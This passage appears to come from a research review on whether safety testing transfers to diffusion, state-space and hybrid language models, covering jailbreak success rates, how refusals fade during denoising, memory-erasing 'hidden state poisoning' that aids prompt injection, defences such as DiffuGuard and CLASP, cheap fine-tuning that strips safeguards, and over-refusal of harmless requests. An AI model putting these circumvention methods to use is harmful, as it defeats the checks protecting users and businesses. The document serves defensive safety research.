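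This reply stops working, by its own logic, when a new model is better at a dangerous task than every model people can already download. The added capability in the earlier formula is then above zero, and the developer can't take it back. In NTIA's terms, restrictions work best before an ability first appears in an open-weight model, so learning from the release would come too late. Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor NTIA gives a number for this threshold, which differs by risk and rises with each stronger release. A cautious developer would stop somewhat below it to allow for abilities the tests missed.

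A new architecture can approach that level quickly. The LLaDA models grew from 8 billion parameters to 100 billion in ten months. Early release is worthwhile only if outside researchers find the important failures in about that time and the developers of the larger models act on those findings.

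## Do safeguards carry over to diffusion models?

Ordinary refusal training works on diffusion models when a harmful request is plainly worded. Diffusion models also resist some deliberate attacks that succeed against autoregressive models, but they fail almost completely against others that exploit the way they fill in text. Most of this evidence comes from research models with seven or eight billion parameters, and different groups have measured very different failure rates for the same model.

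### How a refusal forms

An autoregressive model that opens with "I'm sorry" nearly always goes on to refuse. A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA can fill in other parts of the answer before it writes "sorry". Suppose that on the first pass "sorry" is the most likely word at the second position, with a probability of 40 per cent. If the model is more confident about other positions, the sampler leaves the second one masked until a later pass.

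On the next pass, the words the sampler has just settled affect the prediction, even if they come later in the answer. If those words fit a refusal, the probability of "sorry" might rise to 70 per cent, and the sampler settles it. If they fit a helpful answer, the probability might fall to 10 per cent, and another word fills the position.

Wang and colleagues traced this process in the instruction-following versions of LLaDA and Dream. The refusal words "sorry" and "can't" usually emerged within the first 8 per cent of passes, near the start of the answer. In 98 per cent of LLaDA's harmful answers, a refusal word was at some point the most likely candidate for one of the first 16 positions, but the sampler settled on a refusal word in only 4 per cent of them. It did so in 98 per cent of safe answers. The refusal signal lasted about 21 passes on average in safe answers and 7 in harmful ones.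 Dream showed the same pattern.

In most of these failures, then, the safety training had some effect, but the refusal faded before the sampler settled it. When the researchers made the sampler settle a refusal word on one of the first few passes, models without safety training gave fewer harmful answers. Doing so after the eighth pass made little difference. Wang and colleagues call this heavy dependence on the earliest passes "shallow-step alignment". It resembles the way safety in an autoregressive model depends on the earliest words.

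The position of text within an answer also affects safety, but researchers disagree about how. Wang and colleagues placed a refusal sentence in the answer before generation began. In the version of LLaDA without instruction training, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 86 to 8 per cent when the sentence came at the start, and to 42 per cent when it came three quarters of the way through. Xie and colleagues found instead that the middle of LLaDA's answers matters more for safety than the opening. They also found that attacks on the middle succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for attacks on the opening.

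The two experiments are hard to compare. Xie and colleagues used different test phrases at the start and in the middle, and judged the answers with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues used the same phrases at every position and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. To find out which group is right, someone would have to repeat both experiments with the same phrases and judge.

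### Plain harmful requests

LLaDA and Dream both come in a base version, which has learned only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues sent both versions of each model the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set. LLaDA's base version gave harmful answers to 86.3 per cent of them and its instruct version to 1.3 per cent. For Dream, the rates were 66.5 and 1.9 per cent. Further training can evidently teach a diffusion model to refuse ordinary harmful requests.

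*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with a benchmark designed for diffusion models. It tested the instruct versions of LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream on requests from two other standard sets, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the models received only the request, none gave harmful answers more than 3 per cent of the time.

They then had the sampler settle tokens in six different orders, including random and right to left, and the average rate of harmful answers never exceeded 2 per cent. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry about diffusion models, that changing the order alone would break the refusals.

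Other settings did matter, even without an attack. The models gave harmful answers to about 1 per cent of plain requests at lengths of 128 or 256 tokens, and to about 14 per cent at 1,024 tokens. The sampler's order also affected privacy. In one test, the models played a database manager who had to protect people's private information. On average, they leaked it in 54 per cent of cases when the sampler worked in random order and in 23 per cent when it worked from right to left. A developer who tested only short answers, or only one sampler, could miss these differences.

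### Attacks designed for autoregressive models

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that diffusion itself gives some protection. In its tests on JailbreakBench, a well-known automated attack succeeded 16 per cent of the time against LLaDA 1.5. Earlier work had found a rate of about 50 per cent for Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model. Three other attacks were also less successful against diffusion models than against GPT-4o. Signs of compliance in the intermediate passes often gave way to a refusal by the end.

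Their explanation is that each pass makes an unsafe answer less likely. Let D be the probability that an answer is unsafe, and suppose each pass multiplies D by at most α, a number below 1. After n passes,

D_final ≤ D_start · αⁿ.

If an attack pushes D to 0.8 and α is 0.9, D falls below 0.1 after 20 passes. If α is 1, D stays at 0.8 however many passes there are.

He and colleagues assume this steady reduction but do not prove it. Their measurements fit the assumption for most of the attacks, but one kind of attack kept D high throughout, and a related attack also worked on Gemini Diffusion, a closed model from Google. They estimated D by searching answers for stock safety phrases, which could miss compliance that follows an apology. The comparison with Llama-3-8B is also limited because the two models differ in training as well as in how they generate text. In that test, the researchers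 made LLaDA 1.5 work from left to right, so its ability to use another order can't explain the lower rate.

Xie and colleagues found much less resistance. Each of the eight attacks they tried on LLaDA succeeded between 64 and 80 per cent of the time, as scored by their own judge, so a developer can't count on diffusion to stop attacks from the existing literature. Xie and colleagues didn't run the same attacks on an autoregressive model, so their results don't show whether diffusion helped at all.

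### Attacks that exploit diffusion

The case for new tests is much stronger when an attack exploits diffusion directly. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested four diffusion models against four types of general attack on language models and two types specific to diffusion models. The table shows the average results for each group of attacks.

| Model | Success rate of general attacks | Success rate of diffusion-specific attacks |
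|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 23% | 96% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 24% | 93% |
| Dream | 3% | 99% |
| MMaDA | 45% | 99% |

For Dream, the general attacks alone would have suggested that the model was safe to release.

Mo and colleagues found the same weakness in a different way. When they added misleading context to the plain requests, the rate of harmful answers rose sharply in every model. The combination that worked best on LLaDA increased its rate on the AdvBench requests from 3 to 90 per cent. Even context that warned about the consequences of the harmful act raised the rate to 36 per cent.

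Some models were more vulnerable than others, however. A milder form of misleading context raised the rate to 73 per cent for LLaDA but only 9 per cent for LLaDA-MoE. Both are diffusion models trained from scratch, so diffusion alone can't explain the difference. LLaDA-MoE has a mixture-of-experts design and was trained differently, either of which might have helped. Under the strongest combination, LLaDA-MoE's rate still reached about 60 per cent.

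LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA are research models from 2025 that had far less safety work than a leading commercial model, so their near-total failures may partly reflect thin safety training. The attack on Gemini Diffusion suggests that a large company's safety work does not remove the problem entirely, but there is far less evidence about commercial diffusion models.

### Why the scores disagree

Several groups have tested Dream's instruct version with the same diffusion-specific attack, described by Wen and colleagues. Two of these groups, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* and Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) in *The Tokens Strike Back*, also developed defences and retested DiffuGuard. The results without any defence range from 5 to 99 per cent.

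| Study | Source of requests | Judge | Attack success on Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | JailbreakBench | Llama Guard 3 | 5% |
| Lee and colleagues | JailbreakBench | Average of Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20b | 36% |
| Wang and colleagues | HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | 27% |
| Lee and colleagues | HarmBench | Average of Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20b | 47% |
| Yusuf and colleagues | HarmBench | HarmBench's judge | 82% |
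| Li and colleagues | AdvBench | A language model | 99% |

The choice of judge doesn't explain all of this difference. Yusuf and colleagues also ran Llama Guard on their HarmBench answers, and it flagged 81 per cent, three times the rate that Wang and colleagues measured. Sampler settings, the selection of requests and the text given to the judge could contribute. The judge's verdict may depend on words the attacker supplied as well as the model's own.

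Judges disagree about autoregressive models too. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, a 2026 study of Google's Gemma models, two judges agreed 96 per cent of the time on whether a model had refused, but only slightly more often than chance on whether an answer was harmful.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is too cautious. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Dream refused 33 per cent of these requests when Lee and colleagues tested it and 56 per cent when Yusuf and colleagues did. Some of its apparent resistance to general attacks may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious, which would annoy ordinary users.

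### Defences that change the sampler

DiffuGuard changes how the model generates an answer without changing its weights. Settling the most confident predictions first can keep the model from choosing a refusal word that is slightly less likely than the alternatives, so DiffuGuard adds randomness to the choice on the early passes and reduces it later. After the model finishes the first block of text, DiffuGuard compares its internal state with the one it has when it reads the harmful request alone. A large difference suggests an attack, so DiffuGuard masks part of the block again and has the model rewrite it without the words it used before.

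Li and colleagues report that DiffuGuard, combined with a safety reminder in the model's instructions, cut average attack success across their four models and six attack types from 47.9 to 14.7 per cent. The reminder alone brought the average down to about 33 per cent, and DiffuGuard alone to 27.8 per cent.

The loss of quality was fairly small. LLaDA's score on school mathematics fell from 74.7 to 71.7 per cent and Dream's from 77.5 to 76.4. Choosing positions entirely at random would have lowered LLaDA's score by almost 11 points. Li and colleagues found that DiffuGuard barely slowed generation. However, its check requires the harmful request to be separated from the rest of the attack, which a company handling real users' messages might struggle to do.

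Later tests were less favourable. Lee and colleagues found that, on JailbreakBench, DiffuGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 41 to 34 per cent for LLaDA but raised it from 19 to 42 per cent for Dream. In Yusuf and colleagues' test on Dream, the diffusion-specific attack's success rate fell from 82 to 33 per cent when scored by HarmBench's judge, but rose from 81 to 84 per cent when scored by Llama Guard.

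The quality of the answers may help explain this disagreement. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and garbled text usually scores high. DiffuGuard's full repair method raised the perplexity of Dream's answers to the attack from 11 to 537. HarmBench's judge may have treated many of these answers as too garbled to be harmful. It matters little if an attacker gets garbled answers, but a developer would need to know whether they still contained dangerous information.

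Wang and colleagues' defence is simpler. If a refusal word stays likely for three passes in a row, and clearly more likely than words that signal compliance, the sampler fixes it in the output immediately. On HarmBench requests, this lowered attack success from 29 to 23 per cent for LLaDA and from 10 to 5 per cent for Dream. Under the diffusion-specific attack, the rates fell from 41 to 34 per cent and from 27 to 13 per cent. Neither model lost more than 0.3 points in mathematics, but many attacks still succeeded.

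Lee and colleagues combine two interventions. The first shifts the model's internal activity towards refusal, by an amount that depends on how risky the answer looks so far. The second uses a small classifier to check for harm after the first block of the answer. If the classifier finds any, the system masks the block and most of the user's request, then generates the block again. Average attack success on JailbreakBench fell from 41 to 23 per cent for LLaDA, but only from 19 to 17 per cent for Dream. The defence needed about 20 per cent more computation, or 39 per cent more if the classifier checked every block. LLaDA also lost some accuracy in mathematics.

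### Safety-aware denoising

Another approach adjusts the probability of each word by comparing it with a collection of unsafe texts. The Safety-Aware Denoiser, or SAD, uses the rule

p_safe = p + β(p − p_unsafe).

Here p is the model's usual probability for a word, p_unsafe is the word's probability estimated from the unsafe texts, and β sets the strength of the correction. If p is 0.30, p_unsafe is 0.50 and β is 0.5, the new probability is 0.20. If p_unsafe is lower than p, the word becomes more likely.

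With the right value of β, this rule would produce exactly the intended safe predictions. But finding that value would require comparing each unfinished answer with nearly all the safe text in the training data. SAD therefore uses an approximation based on 500 to 1,000 unsafe examples, so the mathematical guarantee no longer holds.

Yusuf and colleagues developed a version called SADDER that corrects only the positions where the model's internal activity resembles that of harmful answers. They tested both methods by having LLaDA's base version continue prompts likely to lead to toxic text.

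| Method | Unsafe continuations | Perplexity on harmless prompts | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.6% | 17.5 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 18.4 | 32 |
| Generate eight answers and keep the best | 19.0% | 19.5 | 256 |

In this test, SADDER was safer than SAD and damaged ordinary text less. Generating eight answers worked even better but took eight times as many runs, which would cancel much of the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

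These methods were much weaker against deliberate attacks. Under the diffusion-specific attack on Dream, SAD raised attack success from 82 to 85 per cent, and SADDER lowered it to 78. A variant of SADDER that began with full SAD reduced Dream's refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 56 to 18 per cent, but the share of harmful answers to the test's unsafe requests rose from zero to 7 per cent.

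### Defences that change the weights

Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 3,000 harmful requests to produce a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens of its answer, followed by a token that ends it. Even if an attack gets the model to start helpfully, the answer should soon stop. For comparison, they trained another version on the same requests to refuse in the opening words, as an autoregressive model would. The table gives each version's range of results across eight attacks on AdvBench requests, as scored by the researchers' own judge, and its scores on ordinary tasks.

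| Version of LLaDA | Attack success | Mathematics | General knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65–80% | 69.8 | 66.4 | 32.8 |
| Trained to refuse in the opening | 22–36% | 67.4 | 68.2 | 29.6 |
| Trained to refuse in the middle | 4–14% | 68.3 | 65.9 | 30.4 |

Xie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a training method designed for autoregressive models carries over to diffusion models. Training the opening words of the answer gave most of the improvement, and training the middle added a good deal more. Neither version lost more than about three points on any ordinary task. When they redesigned three of the attacks to target the middle of the answer, the attacks succeeded at most about 5 per cent of the time.

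The method was weakest against attacks that disguise the purpose of a request, probably because the training data contained too few examples of them. Xie and colleagues applied it only to LLaDA, so it may work less well on a model that can revise words it has already chosen.

*A2D* proposes broader training that aims to make the model refuse at any position and on any pass. In principle, this should suit diffusion models better than protecting one part of the answer, because the user can change the order of generation. Like training the middle of the answer, it requires a training run but no extra checks during generation.

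### What a converted model inherits

Researchers have so far treated diffusion models as a new kind of model, but models converted from existing ones, such as Dream and DiffusionGemma, may have kept the original models' refusal behavior and its weaknesses.

Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, found that tampering designed for Qwen2.5 also worked on diffusion models converted from it, raising attack success from 1.9 to 73.2 per cent on Dream and from 7.0 to 86.3 per cent on Fast-dLLM. They attribute this to parts of the network involved in refusal that the models still share with Qwen2.5 after conversion.

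DiffusionGemma probably inherited a good deal from Gemma 4 as well. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, Google started with the final, publicly released weights of Gemma 4. The conversion used less than 10 per cent as many training tokens as Gemma 4 itself. Google first trained the model to refine blocks of noisy text, then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers while also training it to finish in fewer passes.

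Gemma 4, the parent model, has fairly good safeguards. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes training against harmful content, including hate speech, harassment and encouragement of suicide. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, automated attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time overall against Gemma 4, compared with 34 per cent against Gemma 3 and 19 per cent against Gemma 2. However, attacks seeking misinformation from Gemma 4 still succeeded 53 per cent of the time. The study used only three runs per model, so the differences between generations are uncertain.

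Attacks that produced harmful answers from one Gemma generation worked on another only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. This contrasts with Qwen2.5 and Dream, although the attacks were of a different kind. Testers can infer little about shared weaknesses from a family name, but they can infer more when models descend directly from the same weights.

The safeguards may still not carry over fully. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, warns that further training and knowledge distillation can weaken safety. Knowledge distillation trains one model to imitate another, which differs from training DiffusionGemma to use fewer passes. But both stages of Google's conversion changed the weights, and either could have changed how the model refuses requests.

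DiffusionGemma also differs from LLaDA and Dream because it can revise words that the sampler has already accepted. It might therefore replace a harmful opening with a refusal, or a refusal with harmful text. Yusuf and colleagues tested a safety-aware denoising method, SADDER, on two other models that can revise their words, Duo and UDLM. It reduced unsafe continuations on UDLM from 69 to 46 per cent, but the experiment measured toxic text, not refusals.

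Public tests of DiffusionGemma's refusals have been informal and too small to give reliable rates. They suggest that it refuses nearly all plain harmful requests, shares at least one weakness with Gemma 4, and fails on some inputs that Gemma 4 can't receive. This pattern is what we would expect if DiffusionGemma had partly inherited Gemma 4's safeguards.

A developer who converts a model to a diffusion model has reason both to reuse the parent model's tests and to add new ones. Suppose testers have found 200 attacks that work on the parent. Those attacks are a sensible place to start with the converted model, because the two share much of their network. If only 20 still work, conversion changed something important, though it did not necessarily make the model safer. The developer still needs tests for inputs that the parent could not accept and for samplers that it could not use, because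 the old attacks don't cover them.

### The comparison that would settle the matter

Most existing comparisons involve models that differ in size, training data and safety training as well as in how they generate text. A better experiment would compare a model with the diffusion model converted from it, using the same requests, judges and answer lengths. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma are well suited to this because DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right. Separating the effect of diffusion from the effect of extra training would require one more version of Gemma 4. The attack success rates below are invented.

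| Version | Attack success | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 4% | Starting point |
| Gemma 4, trained further from left to right on the conversion data | 6% | Extra training |
| DiffusionGemma, writing from left to right | 7% | Learning to generate by diffusion |
| DiffusionGemma, generating by diffusion | 15% | Using diffusion to write the answer |

In this example, diffusion accounts for eight of the 11 extra percentage points. If the rate had jumped to 15 per cent in the second row and stayed there, the extra training would be the cause, and the developer could have found the problem with ordinary left-to-right tests.

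The experiment would need far more requests than many current studies use. With 100 requests per version, a difference between rates of 2 and 5 per cent could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 that would be unlikely. Testers should include harmless requests to detect excessive refusals, and people should check a sample of answers without knowing which version produced them. After the shared tests, testers would run the diffusion-specific attacks on DiffusionGemma in its normal mode, with several samplers.

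Outside researchers could already compare three of the four versions, because Google has published the weights. Only Google could readily create the fourth, which requires the conversion data. If both of DiffusionGemma's modes performed equally well on the shared attacks, developers of similar models could run those attacks in one mode and spend the rest of their effort on inputs that only diffusion allows. If diffusion mode did much worse, they would need to repeat all the refusal tests in that mode before release.

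## Do state-space and hybrid models fail differently?

State-space and hybrid models generate one token at a time, so attacks that exploit how diffusion models fill in text don't apply to them. The important difference is in their memory. Researchers have shown that inserting a short piece of text can make a state-space model lose what it read earlier, and that the same technique makes hybrids easier to hijack. Nobody appears to have shown that it weakens refusals. The few comparisons of refusals find no clear difference between these models and transformers of similar size.

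### What a running state can lose

Suppose a company tells its model never to give out customers' addresses, and a user then pastes in a long document. An attention layer can still look up the instruction after the document, but a state-space layer has only what remains in its running state. In the invented example below, the instruction's contribution to one number in that state shrinks by the decay factor at every token.

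| Text the model reads | Decay factor per token | What remains of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | – | 1.00 |
| 200 tokens of ordinary text | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| 5 tokens that cause rapid forgetting | 0.3 | 0.0020 |
| 200 more tokens of ordinary text | 0.999 | 0.0016 |

Five tokens do far more damage than 200 ordinary ones, and the layer can't undo it because it no longer has the original text. Real layers are less fragile because they hold many such numbers, and training can make the model keep some of them nearly constant. In a hybrid, the attention layers can also still look up the instruction. But attention can give an old instruction too little weight, and some transformers have layers that attend only to the last few thousand tokens.

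In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of memory in models with about seven billion parameters. They took the design of Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a layer that keeps a running state. Each Gated DeltaNet layer needs about one megabyte of memory however long the text is. At 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer in the same configuration needs about 500 times as much.

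The table gives scores on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts. Falcon Mamba is a pure state-space model of similar size, trained on about as many tokens.

| Length of text (tokens) | Olmo 3 (transformer) | Olmo Hybrid | Falcon Mamba (state-space) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 68.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 23.8 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 4.7 |
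| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 0.0 |

Falcon Mamba had different training data, so its architecture may not explain the whole collapse. The hybrid did better than the transformer on long texts, which is evidence against the worry that any model with a running state will forget its instructions. But RULER measures whether a model can find information, not whether it still follows an instruction given 50,000 tokens earlier.

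### Text that erases the memory

By hiding a short phrase in a document, an attacker can make a state-space model lose much of what it read before the phrase. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) tested this on Mamba, Pythia (a transformer of the same size, trained on the same data), a second small transformer and the hybrid Jamba-1.7-Mini. A follow-up by the same researchers, *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), reports that the attack irreversibly damaged Mamba's memory and caused Jamba's performance on information retrieval to collapse.

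They also report that the forgetting attack makes prompt injection more effective against hybrids. In prompt injection, someone hides commands in material the model reads, such as a web page or a job application. *CLASP* rates hybrids as highly vulnerable to the two attacks combined and transformers as moderately vulnerable. It rates the danger to hybrids from the forgetting attack alone as negligible. That is hard to reconcile with Jamba's collapse, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

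These experiments measured retrieval and hijacking, not refusals. Mamba and Pythia had received no fine-tuning, so they had no trained refusals to lose. The attack may affect refusals less than it affects a company's instructions to its model, because those instructions exist only in the text the model has read, while refusal training changes the weights, which no document can erase. Refusals could still suffer in a long conversation if a user reveals a harmful purpose early on and the model no longer retains that information when the user asks for help. No published study appears to compare hybrids and transformers on this risk.

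The CLASP defence checks a document before the main model reads it. A separate Mamba model processes the text, and a small classifier examines that model's internal activity at each token for signs of forgetting. To train and test the classifier, Le Mercier and colleagues made three versions of each of 2,483 résumés: one unchanged, one with malicious phrases added from a set of 15, and one with harmless phrases of similar form in the same places.

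| Malicious phrases in the test | Poisoned résumés caught | Flagged résumés that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Same phrases as in training | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| One phrase left out of training at a time (average) | 96.3% | 97.7% |
| A whole group of similar phrases left out (average of three groups) | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| The hardest of those three groups | 82.6% | 81.8% |

A third of the résumés in the test were poisoned, far more than an employer would normally receive. Even with familiar phrases, CLASP wrongly flagged about 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. If an employer received 100,000 résumés and 100 were poisoned, CLASP would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 400 others. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every flag, partly because the errors may affect people with certain writing styles more. They did not test CLASP on other kinds of document or against attackers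 who know about it, and they did not run a hybrid model behind it.

Open release weakens this defence less than most filters because the detector protects the person running it. An employer who screens résumés would be harmed by a poisoned one and so has every reason to leave the detector on, whereas a person who wants harmful answers will switch off a filter that blocks them. A developer could therefore do some good by publishing such a detector alongside a hybrid's weights.

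### Why stability is not safety

Earlier research on Mamba had looked reassuring. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, proved that small changes do not grow exponentially as a Mamba layer reads on. If a change of size ε enters the layer, the difference it makes after N more tokens is at most on the order of

ε · e^(ζN), where ζ ≤ 0.

Researchers tested whether people could safely run and fine-tune Mamba with less precise arithmetic, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one common low-precision format changed Mamba's scores by an average of 0.48 points and those of Pythia, a transformer, by 0.41. When the researchers also fine-tuned the models at lower precision, Mamba's results changed less than those of comparable transformers. The largest Mamba model tested had 2.8 billion parameters.

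This kind of stability does not protect against the forgetting attack, because the decay that removes rounding errors also removes stored information. In the earlier example, an error of 0.01 at the end of the instruction would shrink to about 0.00002 by the end of the input, and the instruction's trace in the model's state would shrink by the same proportion. A layer that immediately forgot everything would be perfectly stable. The theorem also concerns small changes, whereas an attacker can add whole phrases chosen to produce a low decay factor.

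Even tiny changes to an input can sharply reduce a model's accuracy when an attacker chooses them. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained small models to classify images. On a standard set of photographs, Mamba's accuracy fell from 72.6 to 0.4 per cent after a strong set of attacks slightly altered the pixels. The accuracy of a state-space design with added attention fell from 79.1 to 0.8 per cent. Other kinds of image classifier are just as vulnerable after ordinary training, so the result doesn't show that state-space models are unusually weak. Training on altered images helped both designs, and the one with attention kept more of its accuracy on normal images.

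The 2024 proof may not extend to newer layers. Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped steeply unless they changed two settings in the software that runs the model. They suspect that small rounding differences build up as the model's Gated DeltaNet layers update their state, because storing the state more precisely restored the scores to a similar level. A hybrid's refusal rate could also depend on such settings, so a developer should repeat at least some safety tests with the settings users are likely to have.

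### Refusals in models of similar size

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of refusals. It covers models with seven or eight billion parameters, including RWKV-6, which has a running state but is not a state-space model. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer without any added defence, first to plain harmful requests and then under one widely known attack.

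| Model | Type | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Transformer | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Mistral | Transformer | 26.5% | 98.0% |
| Falcon Mamba | State-space | 10.5% | 98.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Other recurrent | 3.0% | 47.5% |
| Zamba2 | Hybrid | 8.9% | 31.7% |

The two transformers, Llama and Mistral, differ as much as any two models in the table, and the hybrid's results are closer to Llama's than Mistral's are. A newer state-space model, Falcon3-Mamba, answered none of the plain requests. The developers trained these models on different data and with different safety methods, and those differences could easily explain the whole pattern. The figure for RWKV-6 under attack also comes from only 40 requests.

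Bosco and Srinivasan mainly studied how refusal works inside the models. They found that Llama's internal signal for refusal matched Falcon Mamba's once they rotated one model's internal space to align with the other's. Tampering with this signal works on state-space and hybrid models too. Suppressing each model's own signal raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 2.5 to 50.5 per cent in Llama and from 10.5 to 41.5 per cent in Falcon Mamba. In Zamba2, suppressing a signal carried over from Llama raised the rate from 8.9 to 93.3 per cent.

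Safety tools built around this signal need refitting for each architecture, because the best place to read it differs. After refitting, a defence that strengthened the signal whenever a detector found a harmful request cut the attack's success rate from 98 to 5 per cent on Falcon Mamba and from 98 to 14 per cent on Mistral. It worked no better than refusing every request the detector flagged. At one of the two places tested in Zamba2, the detector flagged every harmless request that looked like an attack. Extra training fixed this in the other models but not at that place in Zamba2.

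Research on ordinary transformers gives mixed evidence about how replacing attention should affect safety. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that refusal depends largely on the layers that process each token separately, which most hybrids keep. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds that safety can depend on a few attention components, and hybrids have fewer attention components.

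Larger hybrids also look fairly similar to transformers so far. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) tested models as agents working with computer files, finance and telecoms. Direct attacks succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time on the hybrid Nemotron 3 Ultra and 71.4 per cent on Moonshot's transformer Kimi K2.5. Changing the software around Nemotron cut its rate to 2.9 per cent without making it less useful on average. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) gave the hybrid Nemotron 3 Nano and two transformers the same type of fine-tuning. Afterwards, all three had similar scores for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken hints.

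### Telling architecture from chance

Comparing even a well-matched pair of models could mislead. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with small transformers trained on 25 data mixtures, with three separate runs per mixture. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 attack prompts, and how closely the results for any two models agreed.

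| What the two models share | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.98 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.78 |

Two transformers trained on identical data fail on noticeably different prompts by chance. The most effective of 91 attack templates against one model was also the most effective against a model from another training run in only 27 per cent of pairs. If testers found an attack that worked on a hybrid but not on its matching transformer, they could not tell whether the architecture or chance was responsible.

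Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid are the best-matched large pair, but Merrill and colleagues did not test their safety, which they list as a limitation. They found that further training designed for the transformer carried over unevenly to the hybrid. After nearly the same training, the hybrid scored 4.5 points higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU but only 10.2 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against Olmo 3's 20.4 per cent. Refusal training might also carry over unevenly.

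Researchers could test this by training several small hybrids and several small transformers on the same data and giving them all the same safety training. If the failures of hybrids and transformers correlated at about 0.8, as they do between transformers from different runs, architecture would matter little. A correlation of 0.5 would mean it mattered a good deal. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with only 150 million parameters, so a university group could probably afford the experiment.

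### Hybrids are now common

Large hybrids were new when Jamba appeared in 2024. By April 2026, Merrill and colleagues listed Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H as existing hybrids. Attention makes up about 8 per cent of the layers in Nemotron-H, 15 per cent in Nemotron 3 Nano and 25 per cent in Kimi Linear. A rule that treated every hybrid as novel would now cover some of the most prominent open-weight families.

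Some developers now reuse one hybrid design across several models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that NVIDIA built that model on the same hybrid architecture as the smaller Nemotron 3 Super, so a test designed for one should largely suit the other. A sensible first test would combine the forgetting attack with prompt injection and use very long documents, since *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that the family accepts up to a million tokens.

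Developers are still changing the layers inside their hybrids. Unlike the versions in Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, Olmo Hybrid's version of Gated DeltaNet can reverse the sign of what it has stored as well as shrink it. Merrill and colleagues describe the further training of hybrids as "in its infancy". A developer could therefore release a familiar type of hybrid whose memory behaves in a way nobody has tested for safety. The evidence so far justifies testing whether such a model still follows its instructions when it reads long or hostile documents, but not a separate set of refusal tests for every hybrid.

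## Does red-teaming matter if safeguards can be removed cheaply?

Researchers have mostly measured refusal rates for diffusion, state-space and hybrid models as released. Anyone with the weights can usually remove the refusals quickly and cheaply, and people without the skill can download a copy someone else has altered. Red-teaming a model's refusals therefore does little against determined misuse. It can still protect people who use the model unaltered, especially businesses whose models process text from strangers.

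### Demonstrations from 2023 and 2024

Meta trained its Llama 2-Chat models to refuse harmful requests and red-teamed them extensively before releasing them in 2023. In October 2023, Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200 (*BadLlama*), and the model kept its general abilities. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b* reports similar success with three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and with Mixtral, also for less than $200 and with a single GPU.

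Other researchers spent far less. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, describe experiments from the same month on Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. For less than $0.20, they got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds their fine-tuning had not covered. They concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour the model had already learned. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less severely.

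Volkov removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 using one GPU (*Badllama 3*, July 2024). This took one minute for the 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter model. Volkov put the cost for the smaller model at a few cents.

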